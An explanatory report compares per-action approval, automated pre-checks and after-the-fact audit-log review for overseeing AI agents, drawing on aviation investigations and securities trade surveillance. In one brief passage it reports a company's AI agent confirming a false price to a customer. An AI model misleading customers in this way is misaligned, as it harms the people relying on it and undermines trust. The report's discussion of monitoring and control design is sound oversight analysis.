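# Audit logs reviewed afterwards or approval beforehand: how to oversee automated AI actions

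## What is being compared: permission before an action and review after it

People who run an automated system can control what it does in two ways. They can require permission before an action takes effect, or they can let the action happen, record it and review the record later. The choice now matters a great deal for AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks. An agent can delete files, send messages and make payments, often faster than anyone could read a description of each action.

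For example, an online shop might use an agent to answer customers' emails and issue refunds. At six in the evening, a customer writes that a parcel never arrived. The agent looks up the order, drafts an apology and prepares a refund of $450. If the shop requires permission first, no money or email is sent until an employee has checked the order, the amount and the draft, and the employee can approve or reject them. If the shop reviews actions afterwards, the refund and the email go out within seconds, the software records both in a log, and the employee reads the night's log at nine the next morning.

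Now suppose the agent picked the wrong order, and the customer was owed $45. An employee who reads carefully before approving will catch this, but every customer has to wait, including the many whose refunds were right. With the morning file, nobody waits, but the mistake is fifteen hours old by the time anyone sees it. If the cause was general, such as a mislabelled column in the order database, the agent may have repeated the mistake forty times overnight.

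The file is an audit log, a record of actions kept so that someone can later establish who did what, and under what permission. After-the-fact review is the examination of this log, by people or software, once the actions have taken effect. The fifteen hours are the review delay, which runs from an action to the moment a reviewer recognises it as wrong and can respond. If the only colleague with access to the payment provider starts work at noon, the delay is eighteen hours, because nobody can respond before then.

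*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower measure, the time from a violation until it is recognized as one. In its running example, which resembles the shop, a company's agent looks through customer records, then writes and sends an email. A day later, before anyone at the company has looked, the recipient complains that the email gave away confidential details.

How much harm a delay in review does depends on whether the action is reversible, meaning that someone can undo its effects with acceptable expense or effort after finding it wrong. A refund overpaid to a regular customer probably is, since the shop can ask for the money back. The same refund to a fraudster who empties the account at midnight is not, so an action can become irreversible before anyone reads its log entry. Messages are harder to undo than payments, because a company can send a correction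 but the customer has already read the original. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a toilet-paper company whose email, through a typo, offered 24 rolls for $69.50 instead of 48 rolls. When a customer questioned the increase, the company's AI agent confirmed the false price, and the company suspended the agent.

A third party is a person or organisation that is affected by an action but neither runs the system nor agreed to its use. If a shop's AI agent sends a buyer the home address of a stranger who once received a gift from the shop, the stranger is a third party, and no correction can undo the disclosure.

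### Three things called prior authorisation

Prior authorisation is any permission required before an action may take effect. (This report does not use the term in its American health insurance sense, which is an insurer's advance agreement to cover a treatment.) The definition covers three arrangements that have little in common in practice.

Standing authorisation, such as a licence or a certificate, permits an actor or a whole class of actions without a decision on each action. The shop's manager grants it by giving the agent an account with the payment provider and the right to issue refunds from it, after which nobody approves individual refunds.

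An automated pre-check is software that tests each action against preset limits and blocks any that fail. A developer building a refund agent for Shopify shops outlined one in a forum post, *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds*. The plan had a hard cap at the order's value or about $200, an automatic pause after a streak of errors, and a receipt for every action. It was meant to make merchants comfortable with removing manual approval. The cap would block the mistaken $450 refund, but it would also block a deserved refund of $450 and allow a mistaken refund of $180 on a $180 order.

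Approval per action is prior authorisation in which a person decides on each action separately, as the employee does in the first version of the shop.

Arguments about "prior authorisation" go wrong when they switch between approval of each action, automated pre-checks and standing authorisation. The usual complaint is slowness, which is fair for approval of each action but hardly applies to an automated pre-check. Nian and colleagues cite measurements of Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's requests before they run. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds across 1,000 requests, while a language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to produce its output. However, an employee may notice that a customer's story doesn't make sense, which an automated check such as a $200 cap would miss. Standing authorisation adds no delay to individual actions, but it doesn't check them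 either. Its protection comes from the care someone took before granting it and from the threat of withdrawing it.

### Logs, reviews and live monitoring

Keeping a log and reviewing it are separate tasks. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, and the definition doesn't require anyone to read that record. NIST's catalogue of security controls also treats the two as separate duties, as FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability* sets out for companies that sell cloud services to the US government. One control requires systems to generate audit records. Another requires the organisation to review them for signs of inappropriate or unusual activity and to report what it finds. The review control leaves a blank for how often reviews must happen, and whoever fills it in largely decides the delay, so with weekly reviews an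 error can stand for a week before anyone looks.

A log provides oversight only if someone reads it, though an unread log may still be useful in a lawsuit. Security specialists have treated unread logs as a fault in their own right for years. OWASP's widely used list of web application risks puts failures of logging and monitoring together in the heading of one entry, *A09:2021* (2021). The 2025 edition renamed the category "Logging & Alerting Failures", according to MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A09:2025*. The new name emphasizes getting someone's attention.

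Reviewing a log also achieves little if the log doesn't record what was permitted. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference that a bank may see what an AI shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. In the shop, a log of amounts alone would show that $450 left the account, but not whether it should have. In Nian and colleagues' formal account, checking a log against a rule has three possible outcomes: the action complied, it violated the rule, or the log cannot settle the question. If the rule is "refunds above $200 need a manager's approval" and the log has no field for approvals, it cannot settle whether any of those refunds complied, however many events it contains.

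Live monitoring differs from both approval and after-the-fact review. A person or a program watches actions as they happen and can interrupt them, whereas after-the-fact review works on stored records of completed actions. Live monitoring is easy to confuse with approval because both can involve someone sitting at a screen while the agent works. However, a refund that needs approval waits until the approver responds, while a refund under live monitoring goes out unless the monitor stops it.

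*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that people who use AI assistants for software work combine these methods. They set constraints in advance, follow the work as it happens and review the result afterwards. How closely they supervise depends on risk, the importance of the task, trust and time pressure.

How much harm live monitoring can prevent depends on whether revoking a task halts actions that are pending or in flight, or only those that would start later. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists this among the questions to put to any deployment. A refund that completes in under a second will usually finish before the person watching can stop it, so they can prevent only the next one. A stored log offers even less protection. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for having several AI models vet an agent's actions in advance, gives the example of an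 agent that deletes backups, where the data is gone by the time the log alerts an operator.

### Where a check or a log entry can sit

A language model only produces output, mostly text, so it cannot send an email or move money by itself. To act, it issues a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function. In the shop, a tool call might name the function "issue refund" and give an order number and the amount 450. Ordinary software around the model reads the request and runs the function. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* sorts tools into those that fetch information, those that act on other systems (for instance, by sending an email or updating a customer's record), and other agents that the first agent can call.

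A check belongs between the model's request and the function's execution. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes a system in which a small piece of software wraps each tool and sends every call to a separate service before the tool runs. The service compares the call with the organisation's written policy, logs its decision, and then returns one of three answers: allow, deny, or require a person's approval.

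The system has two modes. In "enforce" mode, a call that the policy denies does not run. In "observe" mode, the call runs, and the service records that the policy would have denied it. The same program, at the same point in the sequence, can therefore be an automated pre-check or only a source of log entries, depending on the mode. Knowing that a company has installed such a layer is not enough to tell which kind of oversight it practises.

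Approval per action uses the same gap. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a page of instructions for developers, gives the example of a tool that cancels customer orders. The developer marks the tool as needing approval. When the model calls it, the software records an interruption instead of running the function, and the whole task pauses. The developer's program can store the paused task and resume it when the decision arrives, so the approver doesn't have to be at a screen, but the customer still has to wait.

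OpenAI advises putting a check next to the tool that carries out the action, because some of its automatic checks cover only the first agent in a chain and others only the agent that writes the final answer. If the shop's main agent hands refunds to a second, specialised agent, a check on the customer's incoming message won't cover the amount of the refund.

A system can log an action before or after executing it. An entry written before a refund shows that the system allowed it, but not that it happened. Shaw deliberately crashed, froze and starved parts of the system over 70 test runs with 155,946 requests. In 287 cases the log held a decision although the requesting software never received an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after that software's two-second deadline. A reviewer who assumed that every allowed action had been completed would have been wrong in some cases. An entry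 written afterwards can show the outcome, but if the system crashes between making the refund and logging it, there is no entry at all. For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends recording both the decision and the outcome.

### The positions, and where they part

Three positions on overseeing AI agents follow from these distinctions. Supporters of review afterwards would let agents act under a standing authorisation, log every action, and correct any errors that reviewers find. Supporters of approval per action want a person to decide on each consequential action before it takes effect. Supporters of fixed limits would set the limits in advance and have software block any action that exceeds them, without involving people in individual decisions.

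The choice between approval beforehand and review afterwards depends on three questions of fact. Can reviewers read the logs fast enough to keep up with the damage? Can they trust the logs? Can anyone undo harm to third parties, who had no say in the arrangement? The more often the answer is no, the weaker the case for reviewing actions only afterwards.

None of the camps can cite a sector that relies on logs alone. Airliners carry flight recorders, but regulators also license the pilots and certify the aircraft. American regulators keep an audit trail of stock orders, but brokers must register and check orders before they reach the market. Advice to companies that deploy agents also combines approval and logging. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says that sending every action to a human reviewer "produces rubber-stamp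 approvals" and sending none produces "unbounded autonomy". It recommends pausing only high-risk operations and logging each approval with the time and the reviewer's identity. OpenAI's guide suggests rating every tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change anything, whether the change is reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. Even the Shopify developer, who wanted to eliminate manual approval, kept a cap and an automatic pause.

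The dispute is over which actions may go ahead without someone deciding on each one first. The shop might let a $20 refund go through and check it in the log later, but hold a $450 refund until the employee decides. Whether the emails need approval may be harder to settle.

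## How aviation uses flight records, and what it approves in advance

Aviation provides the best-known case for reviewing actions afterwards. Nobody can foresee every combination of mechanical fault, weather and human error before a flight, and a crash often kills everyone who could have described it. A recorder that survives lets investigators work out what happened, and a change they propose after one flight can protect every later flight of the same kind. This is a good argument for keeping records in addition to approving the aircraft, the airline and the crew beforehand. Two recent failures also show how much can go wrong between having a record and acting on it.

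### What the recorders keep

An airliner carries two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed, heading and the positions of the controls. US regulations require it to record 88 kinds of measurement on airliners built since August 2002, and it must keep the last 25 hours of data.

The cockpit voice recorder picks up radio transmissions, the pilots' conversations with each other and with ground and cabin crew, and background noise, according to *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), a rule from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Investigators can estimate engine speed from engine noise, and can use a click or a warning tone to work out when something happened.

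Voice recorders have kept far fewer hours than data recorders. The first ones, in 1966, kept 30 minutes, and until recently US rules required only two hours. The device runs whenever the aircraft has power and records over its oldest sound. Two hours is usually enough after a crash, because the loss of power stops the recorder and preserves what came before. After a near miss, however, the aircraft lands and may fly again, and the recorder overwrites the incident unless someone switches it off in time.

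### From a recording to a binding rule

One such loss started the move to 25-hour voice recordings. In July 2017, controllers at San Francisco cleared an Air Canada jet to land on a runway, but the crew lined up with a parallel taxiway. The jet descended to 100 feet and passed over two aircraft before climbing away. By the time Air Canada's managers learned how serious the event was, the voice recorder had overwritten the recording. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates US transport accidents, still found several serious safety problems, but it had no direct evidence of how the pilots had made their decisions or what they thought they were looking at.

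In October 2018, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require 25-hour voice recorders on new aircraft, and listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which a recorder had overwritten its data. The NTSB can only recommend; the FAA or Congress has to make binding rules. The FAA proposed a rule in December 2023, Congress wrote the requirement into law in May 2024, and the FAA issued the final rule in February 2026, eight and a half years after the San Francisco near miss. In the meantime, lost recordings hampered at least 14 more investigations. Cost does not easily explain the delay, since the FAA estimated that a 25-hour recorder adds at most about $5,200 to the price of a new aircraft. The UN's aviation body, ICAO, had adopted the same standard for large new aircraft in 2016, before the near miss.

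The FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice from August 2026, sets out the current requirements. Airliners built since May 16, 2025 must already have a 25-hour recorder. Most other new aircraft that need a voice recorder must have a 25-hour one if built from February 2027 or February 2029, depending on weight. Airlines must refit their existing aircraft by May 16, 2030, and the FAA can enforce that deadline without writing another rule. Until then, an older airliner may still lose the recording of a near miss after two hours.

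The regulator can also reject a recommendation. Homendy (2026), the NTSB's chair, describes one case in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to require tour operators in busy areas to carry equipment that displays nearby traffic and sounds an alert. In November 2024, the FAA replied that its existing requirements were adequate. Two months later, an airliner and a helicopter collided near Washington. At the NTSB's hearing on that collision, an FAA official supported requiring such equipment much more widely.

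### Reviewing flights that did not crash

Crashes are too rare for airlines to learn everything they need from them, so airlines also review ordinary flights. In flight-data monitoring, an airline copies data from its aircraft after they land and looks for signs of trouble, such as an urgent collision warning. Many airlines also send their data to a shared programme called ASIAS, in which a contractor, the MITRE Corporation, removes identifying details and looks for patterns across companies. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the programme grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines, and holds data from the onboard systems of more than 32 million flights.

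These data show what an aircraft did, but often not why. To learn why, airlines and regulators depend on people to report their own mistakes, and those people need a reason to come forward. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, a pilot can report an error to a committee of managers, union representatives and safety officials. If the committee accepts the report, nobody can use it as a basis for discipline. The protection covers only inadvertent breaches and excludes gross negligence, apparent crimes, substance abuse and deliberate falsification.

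Since 1976, NASA has run a second system, which takes reports from anyone who works in aviation. Because NASA runs it, reporters don't have to trust the regulator, the FAA, with their names. The FAA also may not use the reports in enforcement. NASA's team screens the reports for hazards, alerts whoever can deal with urgent ones, and publishes versions without identifying details.

Voice recordings have similar protection. The FAA may not use them to fine pilots or act against their licences. Pilots' unions still objected to 25-hour recording because it also captures earlier flights unrelated to the incident. They feared that airlines would misuse the recordings and that crews would stop talking freely. The FAA decided that investigators' needs outweighed these concerns, but conceded that it does not control how airlines use recordings in their possession.

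The evidence that routine review makes flying safer consists mainly of individual cases. Homendy notes that airlines, manufacturers and the FAA have used flight-data monitoring to identify particular risks and design remedies. One helicopter operator near Washington learned that its aircraft had been setting off collision warnings in airliners, and changed its procedures. The US Army had no such monitoring for its helicopters and didn't know how often they flew above the permitted altitude. These cases make a benefit plausible, but they don't show how many accidents monitoring has prevented. Accident rates alone couldn't show that either, because aircraft, training and warning equipment improved over the same decades. In its case for the 25-hour rule, the FAA says only that more audio "may lead to" better recommendations and policies.

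### What aviation approves before a flight

Several standing authorisations are in place before an airliner takes off with passengers. The manufacturer has a certificate for the design, the airline has a certificate to operate, and the pilots have licences and medical certificates. The controllers who direct the flight have also qualified for their posts.

Air traffic clearances are closer to approving each action beforehand. A controller gives the crew permission to take off, follow a route and land, and the crew asks again when it wants to change something. Some safeguards work without a controller's decision, such as collision-avoidance systems, which issue instructions to climb or descend based on preset rules.

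Aviation uses flight recorders in addition to advance approvals, and the recorder is itself a condition of permission to fly. An airline may not operate a newly built airliner without a 25-hour voice recorder that meets a set technical standard. Proposals for AI "black boxes" copy the recorder, but every airline flight also depends on permissions, so aviation's safety history cannot show that records would be enough without them.

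It doesn't show that permissions are enough, either. In the Washington collision, the NTSB found that the airliner, its pilots and the controllers all had the proper certificates, and the airliner had clearance to land.

### The 737 MAX: a quick warning and a second crash

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Its automatic MCAS system could push the nose down if it detected that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, as the Los Angeles Times (2019) explained in its account of the Indonesian investigation. A false reading from that sensor could make MCAS push the nose down when nothing was wrong.

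Prior authorisation failed first. In 2016, Boeing redesigned MCAS and gave it far more power over the aircraft. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found that the FAA staff who decided how much training pilots would need didn't learn of the change until after the first crash. Majority staff wrote the committee's report, according to its *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The report's judgements of Boeing and the FAA are harsh, but its chronology rests largely on their own documents.

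The airline, Lion Air, missed a chance to use its routine records to prevent the crash. Three days earlier, the captain's display on the same aircraft had shown faulty speed and altitude readings. Lion Air replaced the sensor with a repaired one that was wrong by 21 degrees, and didn't notice the error. Bellamy (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators criticised the airline's record keeping and its pilots' reporting, which could have revealed the problem.

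Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Searchers recovered the data recorder on November 1, according to *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018*, but they didn't find the voice recorder until January. By November 6, Indonesian investigators had indicated that the sensor data were wrong, and Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about the fault. The next day, the FAA issued an emergency directive, a binding order to the aircraft's operators, warning that one false sensor reading could cause repeated nose-down commands. The investigators published a preliminary report on November 28. DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy* (2018) reports that the recorder showed the pilots struggling against an automatic system that kept lowering the nose, though an investigator said it was too early to say whether this had contributed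 to the crash.

The record had therefore revealed the danger within nine days, but the response relied on pilots. Both the bulletin and the directive referred them to an existing emergency procedure without naming MCAS. According to the House committee, the FAA had already decided that the permanent fix was a design change.

In December, FAA staff estimated that if Boeing never fixed the system, the fleet would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its life, with over 2,900 deaths, even with the directive in force. The estimate assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly. The committee thought this assumption far too optimistic, because one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

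The FAA expected a software fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft fly in the meantime. This was partly understandable, because the risk estimate covered about 30 years and a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Fewer than 400 were flying, so by the same calculation the risk over the few months until the fix was much smaller. But the calculation depended on its assumption about pilots, and Boeing kept adding aircraft, nearly 150 in five months. In February, FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to two congressional leaders as a "one-off".

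On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). The crash came 123 days after the directive.

The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, later testified that the agency hadn't known the root cause of the first crash when it let the fleet keep flying. But in written answers, he acknowledged that it had known about the faulty sensor and the part MCAS played. Waiting for a full account of the cause would have meant waiting until after the second crash, because the final Indonesian report only came out in October 2019. The review was fast, but the FAA was wrong to rely on a reminder to pilots and keep the fleet in the air.

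### Washington: thousands of close approaches that nobody had counted

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 67 people aboard died. The helicopter was flying along Route 4, a charted path beside the Potomac that passes under the approach to the airport's runway 33. A helicopter over the eastern bank at the permitted 200 feet would have been only about 75 feet below a landing jet, and closer if it drifted out over the river.

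The NTSB's final report confirms the figure of 15,214 earlier close approaches that news reports gave after the crash. The figure covers October 2021 to December 2024 and counts every time a commercial airplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. That happened in 1.6% of the airport's commercial operations. Much closer encounters were rarer, and the last two rows of the table are subsets of the first.

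| Separation sideways | Separation vertically | Events | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile | Under 400 feet | 15,214 | 390 |
| Under 600 feet | Under 400 feet | 210 | 5.4 |
| Under 1,500 feet | Under 200 feet | 85 | 2.2 |

When NTSB chair Homendy announced the total of 15,214 events in March 2025, FlightGlobal quoted her as saying that the data came from a voluntary reporting system, but the final report bases the counts on radar. Radar doesn't show whether a helicopter's crew had the airplane in sight and permission to pass it, so many of the events may have been within the rules, and the total is not a count of near misses. The 85 closest events are harder to dismiss, and they averaged about two a month for more than three years.

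The radar data existed before the crash, but analysts produced this count only in the days and weeks after it. The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter and didn't routinely count them. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, notes that early and later estimates conflicted, which was one reason the NTSB formed a group to sort out the data.

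One measure that the industry did follow was misleading. Near the airport, collision-avoidance systems issued 13.9 instructions to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7. But these systems give no such instructions below about 900 feet, and the aircraft collided at roughly 278 feet. The systems can still give a milder alert at lower altitudes, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport didn't save those alerts for later review.

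The FAA also had software that picked out risky encounters for staff to review. Between June 2022 and May 2025, a few months after the crash, it flagged 874 around the airport. The reviewers classed none as a near midair collision. According to Homendy, they looked largely at whether anyone had broken the rules, not at how great the risk was. Any review that only compares a log with a rule will miss the danger if the rule itself allows aircraft to pass dangerously close.

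Other organisations each had part of the information. Defense Department policy required the Army to monitor its helicopters' flight data, but the programme had no funding. Of 523 helicopter flights through the part of Route 4 where the collision happened, 260 went above the altitude limit at least once. PSA reviewed collision warnings from its own aircraft, but it had no access to the FAA's radar data, and shared data took three to six months to reach it. Helicopter operators often didn't know that they had triggered a warning in another aircraft.

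After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers from the airport's tower proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members did not recall senior management explaining why nothing came of it. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used the term "hotspots" for places on the ground.

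Some former staff told investigators they had feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one specialist would speak only after retiring. Controllers at the tower, however, said they were comfortable using the protected reporting system. Protection from punishment kept reports coming but didn't oblige anyone to act on them. In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to review the available data or act on recommendations. Other causes included the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet. Six weeks after the crash, the NTSB urgently recommended closing that stretch of Route 4 whenever the runway was in use.

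Approval of individual actions failed that night as well. The controller twice approved the helicopter crew's request for visual separation, which made the crew responsible for seeing the jet and avoiding it. The second approval came less than 20 seconds before the collision. The controller could not see what the crew saw, and an Army instructor later admitted to sometimes reporting traffic in sight before seeing it. The controller was also working the helicopter and airplane positions together, though two people could have split them. Until 2023, the tower's supervisors had to log when and why they combined the two positions. The NTSB concluded that dropping this requirement had made supervisors less likely to weigh the risk, so having to write down a reason can improve a decision even if nobody reads the entry.

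### What makes the method work

Much of aviation's success with flight records depends on conditions other than the recorders themselves. One is that there are relatively few organisations to reach. A single FAA directive can bind every US operator of an aircraft type, and Boeing knew how many 737 MAX aircraft it had delivered. The Army was an important user of Washington's airspace but took no part in the shared data programme, so the other participants' efforts didn't reach it.

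The data also have to be comparable. Flight recorders follow common technical standards, and investigators can get help from abroad in reading them, as Indonesia's did from the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator. Close encounters between aircraft had no common definition, and the NTSB has asked the FAA to create one and publish a database of these encounters.

Investigators need to be independent of the people whose decisions they examine. The NTSB doesn't certify aircraft or run the airspace, so it could name the FAA's choices as a cause of the Washington crash, even though the FAA repeatedly failed to hand over information the NTSB had requested. Between the two 737 MAX crashes, the estimate of future deaths stayed within the FAA, which had certified the aircraft. The House committee never established which senior FAA leaders had seen it.

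Finally, the same types of aircraft fly the same routes thousands of times, so a dangerous pattern can show up as near misses before it kills anyone, and a remedy found after one flight applies to the next. An online shop has the same advantage if its AI agent misreads the same database column every night. But if the agent handles each customer's problem in a new way, the shop will learn much less about future mistakes from its logs.

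## How trade surveillance reviews orders after they are executed

Stock-market regulators review far more events than aviation does, and some of the people they watch are trying to deceive them. A trader who places thousands of orders and cancels almost all of them may be trying to mislead other traders, whereas a helicopter pilot who drifts above the permitted altitude is usually making a mistake.

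The main American tool for this work is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders for shares and exchange-traded options, including orders that never led to a trade. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that regulates these markets, uses it, as do the exchanges, which have a legal duty to police their own members, and FINRA, an industry body that supervises more than 3,200 brokerage firms.

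### One order, many records

Before the CAT, regulators had to ask brokers for trading data. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the questionnaires they once sent on blue paper, which gave the later electronic version its name, "blue sheets". Regulators still use that system, which covers the price, the date, the account and the customer's name, but only for completed trades, so cancelled orders do not appear.

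The CAT tracks an order from the start. Suppose a customer asks broker A to buy 1,000 shares, broker A passes the order to broker B, and broker B sends it to an exchange, where it meets a seller. Each broker reports receiving the order and passing it on, and the exchange reports receiving and executing it. This one purchase produces six records. If the customer changes the price or cancels, the firms handling the order report that too.

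Each firm gives the order its own identifier. FINRA CAT, the FINRA subsidiary that operates the database, links the six records into one history. It matches the identifier broker A reports for the order it sent with the one broker B reports for the order it received, and does the same for each later handoff. The SEC calls this a "daisy chain". FINRA CAT then assigns a single identifier to the whole chain. If broker B reports an identifier that doesn't match broker A's, the chain breaks at that point and someone has to correct it.

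Records from different firms are also hard to compare unless the firms' clocks agree. Brokers must keep the clocks they use for electronic orders within 50 milliseconds of official US time, and exchanges must keep theirs within 100 microseconds. The limit for events that people enter by hand is one second. In November 2026, the SEC proposed writing the 50-millisecond and one-second limits into a federal rule, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep synchronisation logs for at least three years.

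These tolerances limit what a reviewer can conclude. If one broker's clock runs 50 milliseconds fast and another's runs 50 milliseconds slow, their records differ by 100 milliseconds, and an automated trader can place and cancel many orders in that time. The chain of identifiers still shows the sequence of events within one order. Investigators do better with the exchange's timestamps when they need to find out which of two customers' orders came first.

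The data arrive a day late at best. Under the plan that the SEC approved in 2016, the timetable for an order placed on a Monday looks like this, assuming no holidays:

| Deadline (Eastern Time) | Step |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 8 a.m. | Brokers and exchanges report Monday's events |
| Tuesday, noon | The operator checks and links the records and tells firms about errors |
| Thursday, 8 a.m. | Firms submit corrections |
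| Following Monday, 8 a.m. | Regulators have the corrected data |

Regulators can consult less complete versions in the meantime. RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) reports that the SEC allowed looser processing deadlines in March 2026 to save money. Some of these steps may now take longer as a result. Exchanges also watch their own markets live, but each sees only the orders that reach it.

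### From a pattern to a penalty

Spoofing shows why regulators want records of cancelled orders. Spoofers place orders they intend to cancel, to give other traders a false idea of supply or demand.

Suppose buyers are bidding $20.00 for a share and sellers are asking $20.02. A trader who owns 1,000 shares offers them at $20.04, then places orders to buy 50,000 shares at just under $20.00. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids, and one of them buys the 1,000 shares at $20.04. The trader then cancels the orders for 50,000, having made $40 more than by selling immediately at $20.00. Software can repeat this trick hundreds of times a day.

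A check on each order as it arrived would find nothing wrong here. Every order has a valid price and size, and traders often cancel orders for honest reasons, such as a change in the news. The large orders are improper because of the trader's intention, and the best evidence of that is what the trader does next and how often. Reviewers can use this evidence afterwards, but even a faster or stricter check on single orders could not, because it doesn't exist yet when the first large order reaches the market.

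Surveillance software looks for the whole sequence: large orders on one side of the market, a small trade on the other, quick cancellation of the large orders, and repetition. A careful spoofer may place the large buy orders through one broker and sell through another, on a different exchange, so that neither broker sees anything odd. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) assigns each customer a code that stays the same across brokers, so the software can link the orders to the sale.

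After an alert, an analyst first has to rule out innocent explanations. For instance, market makers, which are firms that constantly offer both to buy and to sell, cancel huge numbers of orders simply because prices have moved. If the pattern still looks suspicious, regulators ask the brokers who the customer is and what the customer intended, and may request messages and the trading software. FINRA can fine or expel its members, but it has no such power over a broker's customers, so cases against customers go to the SEC, which can sue, or to prosecutors.

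All this can take years. In March 2017, the SEC sued Avalon, a trading firm based in Ukraine, for manipulating US markets hundreds of thousands of times from late 2012 to 2016, largely with spoofing orders layered at several prices. According to the SEC, Avalon's American broker, Lek Securities, had controls against this practice but relaxed them after Avalon complained. A jury found Avalon liable in November 2019, about seven years after the trading began. Brokers did not yet report to the CAT in those years. CAT data might have made the evidence easier to assemble, but it would not have shortened the court case.

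Overall enforcement figures are a poor guide to how well surveillance works. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2026 fiscal year and obtained about $1.1 billion, continuing a decline, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The agency's enforcement leaders say they don't measure success by such totals. A better test would be to count how many of a year's alerts led to a case and measure the time from the original order to the penalty.

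The European Union relies more on the firms closest to the customer. Since July 2016, its Market Abuse Regulation has required trading venues, and firms that arrange or execute trades, to look for suspicious orders as well as suspicious trades. A firm with a reasonable suspicion must report it to the national regulator without delay and may not warn the customer. The detailed rules require human analysis in addition to any software. American brokers have a similar duty to report suspicious activity to the Treasury, generally within 30 days of detecting it, but regulators are responsible for searching for patterns across the whole market.

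Brokerage staff may know things the CAT does not contain, such as that a customer has just hired a new trader or ignored an earlier warning. But a broker sees only the orders that pass through it, and the Lek case suggests that some brokers would rather keep a profitable customer than question one. European reports also usually concern orders that have already reached the market.

Neither system can stop the order that sets off the alert. The buyer who paid $20.04 has already overpaid by the time anyone reviews the trade. American markets rely on other rules for prevention, which require brokers to check orders before sending them on and halt trading when prices fall too far. Surveillance can end a scheme that depends on repetition, and it can deter other traders if they expect regulators to identify and punish them.

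### The crash that regulators couldn't reconstruct

The CAT grew out of the events of May 6, 2010, when US share indices, already down on the day, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly. Some shares briefly traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

To explain such an event, investigators need each market's order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell at every price. A price can collapse because someone sells a lot or because buyers withdraw their offers, and a list of completed trades doesn't show the withdrawn offers. In a letter defending the CAT, FINRA (2026) recalls the SEC's conclusion that the data then available could not be used to reconstruct the order books for shares accurately or comprehensively.

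Regulators had several audit trails, including one for orders that FINRA had run since the 1990s and another that the options exchanges had. But FINRA's system did not directly receive orders placed on exchanges or the quotes of exchange market makers, and it had no options data. FINRA had to obtain the exchanges' records separately and convert them into a common format. The SEC describes combining such sources as slow and prone to error, partly because the records often lacked a common identifier.

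Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published joint findings on September 30, 2010, 147 days after the crash. They emphasised an automated programme that one large trader had used to sell about $4.1 billion of futures on the S&P 500 share index. A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, and these futures let traders bet on the whole index.

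In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, US prosecutors announced charges against Navinder Singh Sarao, who had traded the same futures from a house in west London. The authorities alleged that on the day of the crash, Sarao's software kept up to $200 million of sell orders in the market and changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times before cancelling them. They also alleged that Sarao kept spoofing for years afterwards. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 and was sentenced in January 2020 to time served and a year of home confinement. How much the spoofing contributed to the crash remains disputed.

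In Sarao's case, it took five years to notice the pattern, attribute it to a person and build a case about that person's intentions. The missing audit trail doesn't explain the delay, because Sarao traded futures on a single exchange, which had its own full record of the orders. The CAT covers shares and listed options, so it would not hold his orders even today. The gaps in the share data did hamper the general reconstruction of the crash.

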